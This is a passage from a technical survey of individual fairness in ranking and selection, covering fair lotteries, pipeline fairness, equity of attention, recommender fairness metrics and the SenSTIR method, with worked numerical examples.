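They also found an algorithm that avoids the impossibility of deciding immediately by letting the employer keep some people waiting. It rejects candidates as they arrive but accepts nobody until the end. With ten places and a tolerance of 0.01 on the fairness condition, it keeps no more than about 120 people waiting, however many apply. The guarantee on quality is looser, since in that case the expected total score, which can be at most 10, could be as much as 2.1 below the best possible.

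### How much depends on the rest of the pool

The last column of the table shows what happens if A's score rises to 0.3. The scores now add up to 2.1, so everyone loses 0.025 instead of gaining it. D's chance falls from 0.925 to 0.875, although nothing about D has changed. The expected total score of the cohort falls too, from 1.3175 to 1.2975, even though one candidate got better and none got worse. (A now has to be treated exactly like B, and the extra probability comes partly from C and D.)

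Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because the chances must add up to k, so raising one person's chance lowers someone else's. But individual fairness doesn't limit this dependence, because it compares two people in the same pool, not the same person in two pools. An employer could use the optimal rule when the scores add up to at least 2 and otherwise choose at random, with equal chances for everyone. The resulting lottery would be individually fair in every pool. Yet if A's score were 0.2, lowering it by 0.01 would cut D's chance from 0.9 to 0.5.

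Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, add the missing requirement that a lottery be smooth, meaning that a small change in one review score can cause only a limited total change in everybody's chances. Their main concern is research funding, where several agencies accept the best proposals outright, reject the worst and hold an even lottery among the rest. In their example, eight proposals compete for two awards. One proposal is sure of funding, and two share an even lottery for the other award. A reviewer then raises a fourth proposal's score by one point, just enough for it to enter the lottery. Its chance rises from zero to one third, and the chances of the other two fall from a half to a third. In real data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, changing one review by one point could shift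 an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs.

They recommend the rule that Bairaktari and colleagues found, with the scores first multiplied by a number that sets how steeply chances rise with quality. If that number is 1, changing one person's score changes everyone's chances by a total of at most twice as much. When A's score rose by 0.2, the four chances changed by a total of 0.3, within the limit of 0.4. Goldberg and colleagues show that neither smoothness nor individual fairness implies the other. For example, always choosing the same k people, whatever their scores, would be perfectly smooth but not individually fair.

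### What later stages do to a fair cohort

Selection is often one of several steps, and the whole process can be unfair even if each step is fair. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and each of five colleges independently and fairly admits one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.2. Their chances of getting into at least one college are then 41 and 67 per cent, a gap of 26 points. Dwork and Ilvento proved that such failures can arise under any nontrivial metric.

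The damage can be worse when a later stage compares the chosen people with one another. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study a company that hires a team and later promotes one of its members. They give two possible teams, with chances of promotion that favour the best qualified as far as individual fairness within the team allows:

| Team 1 | Qualification | Promotion | Team 2 | Qualification | Promotion |
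|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

If the company flips a coin to decide which team to hire, all ten people have the same chance of a job, so the hiring is fair. The promotions are fair within each team, so an auditor who examined the hiring and the promotions separately would pass both. But Alice and Frank are equally qualified, and once hired, Frank is far more likely to be promoted. George even does better than Bob, who is more qualified.

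Good intentions can produce the same result. A company may put its most talented minority employees on the same team so that they can support one another, while spreading talented majority employees across other teams. The minority employees then compete with one another for promotion and for shares of a fixed bonus. Making each of them the only star on a team avoids that competition, but if everyone on a team gets an equal bonus based on its average performance, their weaker colleagues lower their bonuses. A company that wanted to hold a group back could use either arrangement and give a respectable reason for it.

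Managers change pay and promotion policies long after they hire, so Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan look for ways of choosing a cohort that stay fair under a broad class of later policies, rather than requiring the whole process to be fair from start to finish. Their main idea is that similar people need similar chances of being placed in similar cohorts. If any later policy would treat two similar people similarly when one takes the other's place in the same cohort, then PermuteThenClassify and WeightedSampling are fair when everyone's chances are counted from the beginning, including the chance of not being hired.

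These selection methods are not always fair when we compare only the people who were hired, and fairness within that group may matter more if promotion comes years later. For that case, the paper proposes tossing a weighted coin for each person, with similar people getting similar weights. If at least k people win, the company chooses k of the winners at random. Otherwise, it starts again.

The pairing procedure used with the optimal rule is riskier here because it controls each person's chance of selection but not who is selected with whom. With four identical candidates and two places, it never chooses the first and second together, but chooses the first and third together a quarter of the time. If the first candidate's team later received a bonus, the third candidate would sometimes share it, but the second never would.

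### Several ordered slots

The top k people in any ranking form a cohort, so a suitable ranking algorithm would also solve cohort selection. Bairaktari and colleagues knew of none that met their fairness and quality requirements. The closest work, by Bower and colleagues, compares whole lists, and Bairaktari's team could not see how to express their own constraints in that framework. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan also left ranking as an open question.

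Research on online advertising suggests an approach. Ads compete for a person's attention much as candidates compete for places, and the combined outcome can also be unfair even when each advertiser bids fairly. Suppose an employer bids to show a job ad to each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.5. A shop outbids the employer whenever it bids, which it does 80 per cent of the time for the first person and 20 per cent for the second. The first person then sees the job ad with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.4. To prevent this, Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one advertiser at random before anyone bids and letting only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad, though this means fewer ads are shown.

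Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg (2022), in *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search*, study pages with several ad slots, where higher slots get more clicks. They aim to protect the users who see the page, not the advertisers. Two users who are worth nearly the same to every advertiser should see nearly the same ads. An auction that goes to the highest bidder can break this rule badly, because a one-cent difference in bids can replace a job ad with a shopping ad.

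Their auction starts by giving every ad a full unit of probability, then takes probability away, faster from low bids than from high ones, until the total equals the number of slots. In its basic version, each ad loses probability in inverse proportion to its value, up to the full unit. If every ad's value, adjusted for each user's likelihood of clicking on it, differs by at most 5 per cent between two users, their chances of seeing any given ad in slot j or better differ by at most about 9 percentage points. The total value to advertisers is at least three quarters of what sorting by value would achieve, however many slots there are.

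Chawla and colleagues go from sets to an ordered list by solving the problem for one slot, then two, and so on. An ad's chance of appearing in slot j is its chance of being selected with j slots minus its chance with j − 1. This difference is never negative, because an extra slot never lowers an ad's chance of being selected.

The same subtraction works for the rule of Bairaktari and colleagues, and it turns their cohorts into a ranking. With one place, the four candidates' chances are 0, 0.033, 0.333 and 0.633. With two, they are the ones given earlier, and with three they are 0.433, 0.633, 0.933 and 1. Subtracting each set from the next gives a table of position probabilities:

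| Candidate | Score | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.308 | 0.567 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.367 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.067 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.633 | 0.292 | 0.075 | 0 |

Rows and columns sum to one, so the table corresponds to a lottery over orderings. As the number of places grows, the gap between two candidates' chances of selection widens to at most the difference in their scores, then closes again. The widest gap equals the total variation distance between their position distributions, so the table also satisfies the full Lipschitz condition on positions. Since the top k is the best fair cohort for every k, no individually fair lottery has a higher expected DCG when distance means difference in score. The table for the six job seekers came from a linear program, but the same few additions and subtractions also produce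 it.

A ranking built this way depends on the pool, as the cohorts do. If A's score rises to 0.3, D's chance of first place falls from 0.633 to 0.625, and D's chance of reaching the top two falls by the same five points as before.

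## Equity of attention: fairness over many rankings

A lottery gives similar candidates similar chances, but each draw still ranks one above the other. Sites such as Airbnb and Uber rank much the same hosts or drivers thousands of times, so someone who comes low in one list can come higher in the next. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) base a definition of individual fairness on this repetition. They treat readers' attention as a resource to divide and argue that each candidate should get it in proportion to relevance. The principle comes from economics and psychology, where equity means rewarding people in proportion to what they contribute.

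### Why one ranking is not enough

The definition works with shares. One divides each candidate's relevance by the total relevance in the ranking, and each position's weight by the total weight, so that both sets of shares add up to 1. A ranking offers equity of attention if attention divided by relevance is the same for everyone. Since both sets add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, and each candidate's share of attention must equal their share of relevance. (This is Singh and Joachims's merit-proportional exposure with one person in each group.)

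A single ranking almost never gives candidates attention in proportion to their relevance. When Singh and Joachims's six job seekers are ranked by relevance, the first gets 30 per cent of the attention with 17 per cent of the relevance, and the last gets 11 per cent with 16 per cent. Reordering them only changes who gains and who loses, because each position still gets the same attention. For one ranking to be equitable, relevance would have to fall from each candidate to the next at the same rate as attention, so two equally relevant candidates could never both receive a proportionate share.

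Biega and colleagues therefore add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings. If A(i) is candidate i's total attention and R(i) the same candidate's total relevance, the series is fair when A(i)/R(i) is the same for every candidate. This is amortised fairness. To measure how far a series falls short, they add up the gaps:

unfairness = sum over candidates of |A(i) − R(i)|

### Taking turns

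When a new query arrives, the method reorders the relevance-sorted list using the totals from past rankings, without knowledge of future ones. It first calculates how large each candidate's gap would be in each position. An integer linear program, a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers, then assigns one candidate to each position to minimize the sum of the gaps.

The program also sets a quality floor by requiring the new list's DCG to be at least θ times that of the sorted list. If θ is 1, only tied candidates can change places, and if θ is 0, any order is possible.

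Without a floor, one can find the solution by hand. Each candidate has a claim, which is their share of relevance in the new ranking plus any shortfall from earlier rankings, or minus any surplus. Ranking by claim gives the smallest total gap. Suppose candidates A, B and C have relevance shares of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 for a search that people keep repeating, and the three positions draw 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the attention:

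| Round | Claims of A, B and C | Order | Unfairness so far | Unfairness if always sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.44 | C, B, A | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.39, 0.26 | B, A, C | 0.22 | 0.90 |

In the first round, A gets 0.15 too much attention, B gets 0.03 too little and C gets 0.12 too little. C is therefore owed the most in the second round and comes first. A then has exactly the right total, B is 0.06 short and C is 0.06 ahead, so B comes first in the third round. Unfairness rises again in that round because each list divides attention unevenly. Over a long series, though, unfairness stays within narrow bounds while the totals keep growing, so everyone's ratio of attention to relevance approaches 1.

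A quality floor slows this down. In the second round, the order C, B, A has slightly less than 98 per cent of the sorted list's DCG, so a floor of 0.98 would rule it out. The program would have to choose B, C, A instead, which leaves an unfairness of 0.28.

Taking turns also cannot give anyone a larger share of attention than the top position receives. If A had 70 per cent of the relevance but the top position received only 50 per cent of the attention, A's shortfall would keep growing even if A came first every time. More generally, when the same search repeats, equity is possible only if, for every k, the k most relevant candidates' share of relevance is no larger than the top k positions' share of attention.

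The program has a variable for every pair of candidate and position, so a thousand candidates require a million variables. Biega and colleagues therefore reorder only 100 candidates at a time. They include the most relevant candidates, so that some order always meets the floor, and fill the remaining places with those who have the largest claims.

### Tests on synthetic data and Airbnb listings

Biega and colleagues tested the method under two models of attention. In one, the first position gets all the attention, as when Uber shows a customer a single driver. In the other, only the first five positions get any, and each gets half as much as the one above.

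The first experiments used three synthetic data sets of 100 candidates each. In the first data set, everyone was equally relevant, so reordering did not reduce ranking quality. With all attention on the top position, each candidate came first once in every 100 rankings, after which unfairness returned to zero. Halfway through, when 50 candidates had had a turn, unfairness stood at 50. Showing the same order 100 times would bring it to 198.

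In the second data set, relevance fell in equal steps. There were no ties, so every floor above zero made the result less fair, although floors below 0.8 were still fairer than sorting. In the third, relevance fell exponentially, and a floor of 0.5 or higher prevented any change to the sorted order. The five-position model suited this data set much better because attention then fell at almost the same rate as relevance. The program needed to change the order only occasionally, when candidates below fifth place were owed enough attention.

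The Airbnb data covered 3,944 listings in Boston, 1,728 in Geneva and 4,529 in Hong Kong, with guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. One test repeated a single ranking 20,000 times. When the top position got all the attention, always sorting by rating increased unfairness by nearly the maximum of 2 per ranking. Without a quality floor, the method kept unfairness from growing significantly and brought it close to zero each time every listing had had a turn at the top.

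Another test cycled through seven ratings, such as cleanliness and location, 3,000 times. Even a floor of 1 worked very well in this test because many listings tied for the top and their order differed from one rating to another. Biega and colleagues found that the Boston rankings often lost less quality than the floor allowed.

With some floors, because the program reordered only 100 candidates, it eventually could not put any listing with a large claim first without breaking the floor. It then fell back on the sorted order, and unfairness rose steadily. In one Boston test, this lasted until about the 17,000th ranking.

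These results show that the method can balance the totals, but they come from simulations that used a formula to assign attention. Every listing in a city also competed in every search, regardless of its price or available dates. Under the model that gives all attention to the top position, a Hong Kong host would wait about 4,500 searches between turns at the top.

### Proportional treatment and similar treatment

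Biega and colleagues describe equity of attention as in the spirit of individual fairness, with relevance as the measure of similarity. But if the distance between two candidates is the difference in their relevance shares, the Lipschitz condition allows their attention to differ by at most that distance, while equity requires it to differ by exactly that much. Giving everyone equal attention therefore always satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but it satisfies equity only if everyone is equally relevant.

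In another way, equity requires less, because it considers only total attention. As with expected exposure in a lottery, two candidates can have equal totals even if one never comes first and so may never get a booking. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) addresses part of this problem by instead requiring each candidate's total income over a series of rankings to be proportional to relevance.

Proportionality also depends on where the relevance scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5 stars, a host with 4 stars should get 80 per cent as much attention as a host with 5. If the site relabels the same scale as 0 to 4, the hosts have 3 and 4 stars, and the figure drops to 75 per cent. A Lipschitz condition based on the difference in stars would not change. Biega and colleagues rescale ratings linearly and say that a platform could use another conversion if it knows how ratings relate to what people deserve,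 though few platforms are likely to know this.

A more serious problem is that the definition takes relevance as given. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) points out that research on fair exposure leaves worthiness undefined and often uses relevance in its place. If prejudiced guests lower a host's ratings by 10 per cent, equity of attention lowers the host's attention by about as much, and the unfairness measure can still be zero. When a site suspects bias it cannot correct, Biega and colleagues suggest equality of attention, which gives everyone the same total regardless of relevance. They also suggest it for an informational list of election candidates, where no query makes one person more relevant than another.

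Compensation also takes time. Biega and colleagues ran about 20,000 queries on data from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and ranked the authors of 500 answers for each. Most authors appeared in few of the rankings, so evening out their attention would take longer. A person who applies for one job appears in only one ranking and never gets compensation. If C left after the first round of the earlier example, C's shortfall of 0.12 would be permanent. (A lottery can at least give such a person the right expected share before the draw.)

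Equity carries over from individuals to groups. If every woman's total attention equals her total relevance, adding up the totals shows that the same is true of women as a whole. If the match is imperfect, the group's gap is at most the sum of its members' gaps, and it may be smaller because one member's surplus can cancel another's shortfall. For the same reason, equity between groups does not guarantee equity for individuals. Singh and Joachims's biased coin, for example, achieved equity between groups but not for individuals. Equity for individuals also does not give two groups equal exposure when their measured relevance differs.

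### Who bears the unfairness, and when

Adding up everyone's gaps hides how they are distributed. A total of 1 could mean two people with gaps of 0.5 each or a hundred people with gaps of 0.01 each. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang et al., 2025) proposes DistFaiR, a family of measures that use the worst-off individual's gap instead of the sum. Some of these measures also compare the whole distribution of a person's attention with that of their relevance, whereas Biega's team compares only totals.

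One of their distances, the Wasserstein distance, sorts a candidate's attention values across the rankings from smallest to largest, does the same for relevance, and averages the absolute differences between matching entries. In the earlier example, C's relevance was always 0.32, while C's attention was 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20. C's total was only 0.06 short after three rounds, but the average difference is 0.14. The worst-off candidate's distance is 0.14 after taking turns and 0.15 after three sorted lists. Taking turns cut Biega's measure from 0.90 to 0.22 but hardly lowers this distance, because a surplus in one round no longer cancels a shortfall in another. When relevance varies between queries, a candidate's varying attention can match it better.

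The right measure depends on what people need attention for. For a host who needs a certain number of bookings a year, measuring total attention may be enough. Someone who has to pay rent every month also needs attention to be steady.

Balagopalan and colleagues compared their method, DistFaiR, with Biega's on four data sets. One contained reviews of 6,197 doctors, whom a language model ranked for 60 queries such as "short wait time". Biega's method reduced the worst-off doctor's gap between mean attention and mean relevance by 28 per cent, and DistFaiR reduced it by 70 per cent. On the other three data sets, one of Wikipedia articles and two synthetic, the methods came within about a percentage point of each other. DistFaiR did worse on Biega's measure, as expected, because it protects the worst-off person instead of minimising the sum of the gaps.

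They also proved that if a group's attention and relevance are the averages over its members, then for suitable distances the worst group's unfairness never exceeds the worst individual's. Within this limit, group unfairness can still rise as individual unfairness falls. In one synthetic data set, the version of DistFaiR that compares means reduced the worst individual gap by 62 per cent but increased the group gap by 36 per cent.

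Their other criticism is that attention is not always welcome. Suppose two equally relevant dentists appear in two searches, "good dentist" and "rude dentist", and the top position gets all the attention. If each comes first once, their totals are equal and Biega's measure is zero, although one dentist was first only for rudeness. Balagopalan and colleagues multiply attention and relevance by the query's polarity, here +1 for the first search and −1 for the second. Each dentist's total relevance is then 0, but their total attention is +1 and −1, so the measure is no longer zero and shows the unfairness. In their tests, ignoring polarity often made rankings look fairer than they were, especially in comparisons between groups.

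### Reading published scores

People who evaluate recommender systems use a version of Biega's measure called Inequity of Amortized Attention (IAA), which runs from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair). *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (2024) gives its usual form, which takes the absolute difference between each item's attention and its relevance to a user, then averages over all items and then over users. Attention and relevance each run from 0 to 1, rather than being shares that add up to 1.

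These changes reverse much of what the measure rewards. Rampisela (2025) shows in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that the fairest possible list for a single user ranks items by relevance. The same was true in the first round of the earlier example, where no other order left less unfairness. The total gap in one list is smallest when the most relevant items get the most attention. Only past shortfalls can make another order fairer, and scoring each user's single list separately does not account for them. Separate scoring also prevents an item's low position for one user from offsetting its high position for another.

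Rampisela tested the measure with four recommender systems on data about music, beauty products, videos and films. IAA ranked the systems similarly to measures of recommendation quality, with rank correlations from 0.57 to 1 (identical order). When Rampisela reordered one system's music recommendations to spread attention over more artists, the Gini index of exposure fell from 0.87 to 0.73, where 0 means every item gets equal exposure. But IAA, rescaled so that 0 is the fairest possible result and 1 the least fair, rose from 0.75 to 0.89. A good score on this version therefore mainly shows that the recommendations are accurate, not that items received their fair share of exposure across the whole site.

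The original scores are also misleadingly low. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, suppose a user likes ten and the system shows ten others, with attention falling evenly from 1 at the top to 0 in tenth place. The ten liked items each have a gap of 1, and the gaps for the ten shown add up to 5. Dividing the total of 15 by 10,000 gives 0.0015, which looks almost perfectly fair. Showing the ten liked items instead would give 0.0005. In Rampisela's tests, the original scores ranged from about 0.001 to 0.011, while the rescaled scores for the same recommendations ranged from 0.75 to almost 1. An unscaled score of 0.004 is therefore hard to interpret without the best and worst scores possible on the same data.

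Missing data can change the result too, because evaluators usually count an item as irrelevant if the user has never interacted with it. In one of Rampisela's examples, two of five items are relevant and the relevance of the other three is unknown. The score is 0.2 if those three are irrelevant and 0.8 if they are all relevant.

Another measure, Individual Fairness Disparity, compares pairs of items. One version multiplies each item's attention by its relevance, then averages the squared differences between these products. If a list shows no relevant items, every product is zero and the list gets the best possible score. IAA usually gives the same list its worst score, although both measures are meant to relate attention to relevance. Rampisela still recommends a rescaled form of this version as one of the better choices, partly because missing relevance data affects it less. The rescaled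 score is meaningful only alongside a separate measure of recommendation quality.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, score relevance and fairness separately, then work out which combinations of the two scores are the best possible on the data. These combinations form a frontier, and they evaluate each system by its distance from a chosen point on it, such as the midpoint. In their example with three systems, averaging the two scores favours the system with the best fairness, whereas the distance favours a more balanced one. Separate scores avoid rewarding accuracy as fairness, but the fairness score ignores merit, so it measures how evenly a site spreads exposure and not whether each item's share is proportional to its relevance.

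## Individually Fair Ranking: comparing whole lists

Equity of attention inherits any prejudice in the relevance scores. *Individually Fair Ranking* (Bower, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) compares whole lists instead of the people within one list. For example, a fair ranker should order a set of job applicants the same way if every applicant's sex were changed. More generally, two sets of candidates that differ only in ways tied to a protected attribute should get nearly the same probability distribution over rankings.

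Bower and colleagues' method, SenSTIR (Sensitive Set Transport Invariant Ranking), builds this requirement into the ranker's training. Methods that reorder a finished ranker's output depend on its scores, which may be biased. For example, if the training data contain no highly ranked minority candidates, a ranker may learn to score all minority candidates low. Bower and colleagues argue that their ranker could still place a strong minority candidate correctly.

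### A metric that leaves out sensitive differences

SenSTIR starts from a distance metric that is small whenever two candidates differ only in ways that should not matter. Bower and colleagues learn this metric with a method from *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019). They represent each candidate as a list of numerical features and fit a regression that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. The regression's coefficients give a direction in feature space. This direction and the attribute's own feature span the sensitive subspace. The distance between two candidates is the straight-line distance after removing the part of their difference that lies in this subspace. A metric built this way for age leaves out both age and the combination of other features that best predicts it.

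The recipe needs people's protected attributes only to learn the metric, and a small sample is enough. If nobody has recorded the attribute, one can use groups of examples that deserve equal treatment, such as first names, and treat the main differences within each group as sensitive. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) shows that this introduces error when members of a group also differ in relevant ways. The paper bounds the error by 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of the weakest sensitive variation to the strongest variation of any other kind. The bound is 0.1 when r is 11, but it rises to 1 when r is 2, which guarantees nothing because 1 is the largest error possible. For such cases the paper suggests asking people whether pairs of examples are comparable, a method that is less efficient with good data but handles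 mixed groups better.

The choice of examples used to build the metric matters. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a program to score words as positive or negative, and it scored typically white names 7.01 points higher on average than typically black ones. Training with a metric based on the 94 names in the test itself cut the gap to 0.11, while a metric based on 11,000 New York baby names cut it to 0.30. They also compared two sentences without names, one proposing Italian food and the other Mexican food. The original gap of 4.10 fell to 0.23 with the broad list of names but only to 1.11 with the narrow one, a failure to generalize that they call fairness over-fitting.

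### The distance between two sets

Bower and colleagues turn distances between candidates into a distance between sets using optimal transport, the earthmover distance that Dwork and colleagues applied to groups. They pair the candidates in the first set one-to-one with those in the second, choosing the pairing with the smallest average distance between paired candidates. That average is the distance between the sets.

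Averaging makes one person's change count for less in a longer list. In a list of 20, moving one candidate by 0.2 moves the set by at most 0.01.

### The objective, with two résumés

The ranker gives each candidate a score and then holds a lottery. It draws the first place with probabilities proportional to e raised to each candidate's score, draws the second place from the remaining candidates in the same way, and continues down the list. Training maximises

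average NDCG − ρ × R

where NDCG is a list's DCG divided by the highest DCG possible for that list. R is the penalty. Imagine an adversary who replaces every candidate set in the data with another set, under the rule that the replacements lie at an average distance of at most ε from the originals. R is the largest average change in scores that the adversary can cause, where the change for one set is half the sum of the squared differences in its candidates' scores. The number ρ sets the weight of the penalty, and ρ = 0 gives ordinary training.

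Suppose two people apply for a job. Their résumés contain a test mark and a feature for sex, which is −1 for a woman and +1 for a man. Past recruiters favoured men, and the ranker has learned to compute a score as five times the test mark plus the sex feature:

| Applicant | Test mark | Score | Score with both sexes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Man | 0.6 | 4 | 2 |

The metric leaves out sex, so the distance between two résumés is the difference in test marks. Matching each applicant with their own altered copy gives a distance of 0, whereas matching them crosswise gives 0.2 per pair, so the distance between the original and altered sets is 0. Yet the woman's chance of first place is 27 per cent in the original set and 95 per cent in the altered one. Both scores change by 2, so half the sum of the squared changes for this set is (4 + 4)/2 = 4.

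If the ranker drops the sex feature, the scores are 4 and 3 in both sets, and the woman comes first 73 per cent of the time. This ranker fits the biased data less well, with expected NDCG falling from 0.90 to 0.73 if the recruiters marked only the man as relevant. But the change in scores between the sets falls from 4 to 0, so the neutral ranker does better on the objective when ρ is above about 0.043.

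The example also shows a flaw in the formula. If the two résumés are listed in the opposite order, the set distance stays at 0, but the neutral ranker's scores, compared line by line, go from (4, 3) to (3, 4). The formula counts this as a change of 1, although the applicants are the same. Taken literally, R is zero only for a ranker that scores everyone equally. Training probably avoids the problem because its search starts from the original candidates and moves in small steps, so it is unlikely to swap two of them. Comparing the scores of matched candidates would remove the flaw.

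### Searching for the worst nearby set

Nobody can check every possible replacement. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, the version of the method for classifiers, showed how to replace the limit on average distance with a price, λ, for each unit of distance. This lets the adversary deal with each set separately, by looking for the altered set with the largest change in scores minus λ times the distance. Training repeats four steps:

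1. Draw a small batch of candidate sets.
2. Alter the candidates' features in each set, a little at a time, in whatever direction most increases the change in scores minus the cost. The first round of changes stays within the sensitive subspace, where movement is free, and the second can go anywhere.
3. Raise λ if the altered sets are on average further than ε from the originals, and lower it if they are closer.
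4. Adjust the ranker to increase NDCG and to bring the scores of the original and altered sets closer together.

The altered candidates need not resemble real people. The search can produce a candidate whose sex feature is 0.4, or one with a combination of age and savings that nobody has. The search can therefore find unfair treatment that no pair of people in the data would reveal, but it may also consider candidates who will never apply.

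### What the certificate guarantees

Bower and colleagues call their rankers certifiably fair because one can compute R on the training sets after training. They proved that, with high probability, this value is close to R over the whole population of candidate sets. Sampling adds a possible error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training sets. The learned metric adds another, D × η/ε, where D is the largest possible change in scores and η is the largest error in the metric. More training sets do not reduce this second error, and if η is as large as ε, the result guarantees nothing.

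The sampling part is also large at realistic sample sizes because it includes the term 48 × D × (the largest distance between candidates)/(ε√n). Bower and colleagues set ε to 0.01 for their biggest data set, which had 33,060 training sets. If candidates can be 1 apart, this term alone exceeds D unless there are more than 23 million training sets. The theorem therefore shows that the certificate becomes reliable as data accumulate, but it gives little assurance about the rankers they trained. The computed R may also be too low, because a step-by-step search can miss the worst set.

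Even an exact certificate covers only the average. If R is 0.01, up to a tenth of the lists could still change by 0.1, by the same reasoning Yurochkin and Sun use for classifiers. A ranker that gives everyone the same score would also pass perfectly.

### Three experiments

Bower and colleagues tested SenSTIR with rankers that compute a weighted sum of the features. They compared it with ordinary training and with "Project", which removes the sensitive directions from the data and then trains as usual. They also compared it with Fair-PG-Rank, a later method by Singh and Joachims that trains a ranker to keep each group's exposure in proportion to its relevance.

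The first data set was synthetic, with 100 training lists and 100 test lists of ten items each. Each item had two features between 0 and 3, and its relevance was their sum, capped at 5. About two items in each list belonged to a minority, and their second feature always appeared as 0, whatever its true value. The learned metric left out almost exactly this feature. Ordinary training gave very different scores to minority and majority items of nearly equal relevance, while SenSTIR with ρ = 0.001 gave such a pair nearly equal scores.

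They also paired each test list with the closest other test list under the metric and checked whether items kept their positions. Under ordinary training, even the most stable items, those at the top and bottom, moved more than half the time. Fair-PG-Rank was even less stable, while SenSTIR became stable as ρ rose. This stability made SenSTIR's rankings less accurate, because the second feature was part of relevance. A majority item with features 1 and 3 has a relevance of 4, and one with features 1 and 0 has a relevance of 1, but a ranker that doesn't use the second feature scores them equally.

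The second experiment used German Credit, a data set of 1,000 people labelled as creditworthy or not. Bower and colleagues drew lists of ten people, about four of them creditworthy, and built the metric to leave out age. They then changed each person's recorded sex and compared the rankings before and after using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders. SenSTIR reached a tau of 1 while keeping a relatively high NDCG. Project did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because a ranker without age relies more on sex.

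Bower and colleagues take this as a sign that fairness generalised from age to sex. The result is encouraging, but the regression that predicts age uses sex as an input, so the sensitive direction already partly covers sex. The test is also easy to pass, since a ranker that leaves out the sex feature would score 1 too.

The third data set came from Microsoft and contained lists of 20 web pages from a search engine, each page with more than 130 features. The data did not include people, so page quality served as the protected attribute. SenSTIR's NDCG fell gradually as its rankings became more stable and its group exposure more proportional. As Fair-PG-Rank's penalty increased, both its NDCG and its group exposure got worse, and its NDCG could fall below that of random weights. Bower and colleagues had to write their own version of Fair-PG-Rank for this test because the original code would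 not run on the data. The test shows that SenSTIR works at scale, but it provides little evidence about fairness to people, because page quality is also a good reason to rank a page higher.

### Does individual fairness bring group fairness?

On German Credit, SenSTIR usually had a smaller gap in group exposure than Fair-PG-Rank at the same NDCG, although only Fair-PG-Rank is trained to reduce that gap. Bower and colleagues conclude that enforcing individual fairness can be enough for group fairness, but not the reverse. Rampisela later described this relationship as known.

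Yurochkin and colleagues had found a similar pattern in classifiers that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. They compared pairs of records that differed only in whether the person was a husband or a wife:

| Training method | Same prediction for husband and wife | Gap between the sexes in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 0.179 |
| Adversarial debiasing (a group method) | 80.7% | 0.082 |
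| Individual fairness | 93.4% | 0.068 |

The group method halved the gap between the sexes but treated matching husbands and wives less consistently than ordinary training did. This counterexample shows that group fairness does not guarantee individual fairness.

Whether individual fairness also leads to group fairness depends on the metric. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness keeps two groups' outcomes close when the groups are close under the metric. Bower and colleagues build the metric by removing the direction that best predicts group membership, which tends to bring the groups closer. In the synthetic data, this makes the groups almost indistinguishable, because the only remaining feature has the same distribution in both. On German Credit, the metric left out age, and the exposure test compared people under 25 with everyone else.

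Any penalty that draws scores together tends to improve the exposure measure. The measure divides each group's exposure by its relevance and counts a gap only when the more relevant group has the higher ratio. A uniform lottery gives both groups the same exposure, so the more relevant group has the lower ratio and the lottery scores perfectly. Comparing methods at the same NDCG corrects for part of this effect, but a measure that counted gaps in both directions would be a stricter test.

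A ranker can pass an individual fairness test and still favor one group, as the example of the six job seekers shows. Suppose a ranker computes their relevance without using sex or anything related to it, and sorts by the result. Changing everyone's sex leaves the order unchanged, so the ranker passes, but the three men still hold the top three places. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* imposes both individual and group fairness requirements, which is safer when both matter.

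### What invariance leaves open

The same sorted list still has steep drops in exposure between adjacent positions. Changing a protected attribute tests whether that attribute affects the order, but it doesn't limit how much a small relevant difference can change exposure.

The criterion does settle the case of two applicants who are identical except that one is a woman and the other a man. Swapping their sexes turns each résumé into the other. If the lottery depends only on the résumés and stays the same after the swap, each applicant must have the same chance of ranking above the other. Candidates who differ slightly in merit still need a Lipschitz condition on positions or a rule for sharing exposure. Bower and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to fair exposure.

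Invariance also depends on which differences count as sensitive. If women in a data set have more career breaks, a regression that predicts sex will put some weight on breaks, and the metric will partly disregard them. Whether the metric should disregard them is a moral question that a regression coefficient cannot settle, because it measures only how well breaks predict sex. The regression also cannot show whether being a woman led to the breaks, which counterfactual fairness addresses with a causal model.

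### Later work

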